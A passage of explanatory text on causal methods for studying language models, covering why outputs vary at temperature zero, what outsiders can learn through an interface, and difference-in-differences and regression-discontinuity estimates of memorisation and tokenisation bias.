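At temperature zero the sampler always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, investigated why. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of their study posted on OpenAI's user forum, reports that one prompt produced 80 distinct completions at temperature zero. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that the runs split at the 103rd token, where 992 continued one way and eight the other.

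The variation in outputs begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the common explanation that outputs vary because the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order is incomplete, since the individual steps of a forward pass can be perfectly repeatable when the input size is fixed.

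A busy server processes many users' requests together in batches of varying size. The batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of nondeterminism. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost tied tokens comes first, and all the later text then follows from a different token. Willison (2025) quotes the original study's observation that servers without graphics chips have the same problem.

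When batching makes one user's output depend on how many other people are using the server, it breaks the assumption of no interference, as contagion does in a vaccine study. "The output on this prompt with this patch" then has no single value until someone specifies the batch.

Mixture-of-experts models are probably more exposed to this than others. In these models, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which changes the computation by much more than rounding alone. In some systems each expert also accepts only a limited number of tokens at a time, so one user's tokens can displace another's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists such routing among the sources of variation that can depend on a server's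 load.

Rounding also means that a model's probabilities are not perfectly deterministic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several models, chips and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. We expect this pattern because a small change ε in the logit of a token with probability p changes the probability by about p(1 − p)ε, which is 0.25ε when p is 0.5 and about 0.01ε when p is 0.01.

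Running requests one at a time does not remove every difference. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran them this way and studied a remaining source of divergence, prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin the same way. This changes how many tokens the next forward pass handles, which can change the rounding. An earlier run can therefore affect a later one, much as a drug's lingering effects can distort later results in a crossover experiment.

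Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All the completions were then identical, but in a speed test the run time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly limit deterministic computation to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a simpler method, padding every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model is writing its response. Neither method removes the need to record the sampler's random state, which is a separate source of variation.

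Researchers who patch a model on their own computer can avoid most of these problems by using the same batch size and cache settings for the patched and unpatched runs. They can also replace an activation with its own value, which should leave the output unchanged. Any change that does appear is a measure of the numerical noise, and effects of about that size are not worth interpreting.

### Models behind an interface

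The companies behind the most popular commercial models let outsiders send prompts and read responses, but do not release the weights. Outsiders can still run experiments by varying the prompt. They choose it themselves, so nothing confounds it with the output, and they can send each version as often as they like. If the interface does not report probabilities, they must estimate them from repeated samples, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same sample sizes as for patched runs.

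According to Beckers, one advantage of the simple semantics is that outsiders can use it. The Gumbel-max method requires control over the sampler, or at least access to the logits for every token, and outsiders often have neither.

Outsiders cannot patch activations, however, and experiments on prompts cannot reveal everything that patching can. The two networks that added three numbers, one with two hidden units and the other with three, gave the same output on every input, so someone who could only send inputs would never discover that one of them stored x + y in a single unit. They could measure the total effect of changing a prompt, but not how much of that effect passed through a particular attention head.

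Text the model has already written is a partial exception, because it is a mediator that people can read and sometimes edit. When Chatzi and colleagues studied the invented census records, they measured the total effect of a person's sex on income by letting the model rewrite everything after the sex field. They measured the direct effect by keeping the attributes in between, such as occupation, and letting the model rewrite only the income. The same design works through any interface that lets the user supply the beginning of a response, but it doesn't show which activations carried either effect.

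An interface also makes it harder to know what the treatment was. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently when run by different companies. Differences in software, numerical precision and prompt formatting could explain this. A user who sends the same prompt on two days may be testing two versions of a system.

Patching a similar model with public weights can suggest what happens inside a closed one. But the two models' components may compute different functions, so in a selection diagram S could point to any component, and outsiders can't check which ones differ. The company that trained the closed model can patch it directly.

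### What if the model had trained on different data?

Weights are fixed when we study a single run, but they are an outcome when we ask about training. We cannot tell from the final weights alone whether the model would still be able to recite an article if that article had not been in its training data, just as we cannot tell from a patient's current state what would have happened without a drug.

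Training is also a computer program, so in principle someone could run it again without the article. To learn how the article affected one specific model, they would need the same starting weights, the same order for the rest of the data, and matching numerical behaviour. This would be extremely expensive for a large model, and each article would need its own run. Researchers who do retrain usually train several models with different random choices and average the results, which measures the article's effect on that type of model rather than on the original model.

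The alternative is to use data from a single training run, which requires the observational methods that patching made unnecessary. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. This ability is measured by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Simply comparing training texts with texts that the model never trained on could give a biased estimate, because the two groups might differ in difficulty.

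They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the average log-likelihood of a batch of texts rises from −100 just before the model trains on it to −88 some time later. Over the same period, the average for texts outside the training data rises from −104 to −97 because the model is improving in general.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
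| Texts in the batch | −100 | −88 | +12 |
| Texts outside the training data | −104 | −97 | +7 |
| Difference | 4 | 9 | +5 |

The estimated effect is 5. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give 9, but the texts in the batch were already easier by 4.

The main assumption is parallel trends: the texts in the batch would also have improved by 7 if the model had not trained on them. Nobody can observe this, because the model did train on them. A second assumption is no anticipation, which means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. A difference in how fast the two groups become easier would bias the result, though a constant difference in difficulty would not. For example, if the model later trained on other chapters of the same books, texts in the batch might improve faster for that reason alone.

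Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data, its order and many intermediate versions of the models. They tested the models on 16,300 texts at 96 points in training. The effect of training on a text was strongest immediately afterwards, then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. Larger models memorised more and for longer. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no statistically significant memorisation beyond the initial effect, although a small effect could have gone undetected. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had best memorised the texts they were trained on most recently.

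These results are averages over groups of texts. Under the assumptions, the design identifies how much a model memorised from one stage of its training, but not whether it memorised a particular article.

### A cutoff in the vocabulary

Another training choice is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokeniser with "hello" in its vocabulary turns the word into one token, while another might split it into "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this difference affects the probability that a trained model gives to the word.

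We could feed "he" and "llo" to a model trained with "hello" as one token and measure the effect on its output exactly. But the model would rarely, if ever, have seen the word split that way, so this would not show how a model trained on the split version would behave. Comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would not show this either, because tokenisers' vocabularies are built from common words, so the two groups also differ in frequency.

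Regression discontinuity, the design the researchers used, relies on a cutoff. Common tokenisers build their vocabulary one token at a time, with the most useful first, and stop at a size that someone has set in advance. With a cutoff of 32,000, the token ranked 31,999 is in and the token ranked 32,001 is out, although the two are about equally common. The estimate is the jump in average log-probability at the cutoff:

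effect = (limit from just inside the cutoff) − (limit from just outside the cutoff)

Too few tokens lie right at the cutoff to measure the jump directly, so the researchers fitted a line with a jump at the cutoff to the tokens in a window of about 5,000 around it. The design assumes continuity, meaning that the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank if the tokeniser treated tokens on both sides alike. This is more plausible than most such assumptions because the cutoff is an arbitrary round number, and there is no obvious reason why anything else about a token should change there.

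In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside. The difference is 2.88, so being a single token made a string of characters more than 17 times as probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. Estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 tokens but stabilized with at least 1,000 tokens on each side.

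The result is an average for tokens near the cutoff. It may not hold for very common words, which any reasonable vocabulary would include, but the researchers think it may extend beyond the window because the fitted lines were almost flat. They had to train their own models because developers who release a model seldom publish which tokens would have come next in the ranking. Without that information, an outsider could not have used this design on most existing models, even with access to every weight.
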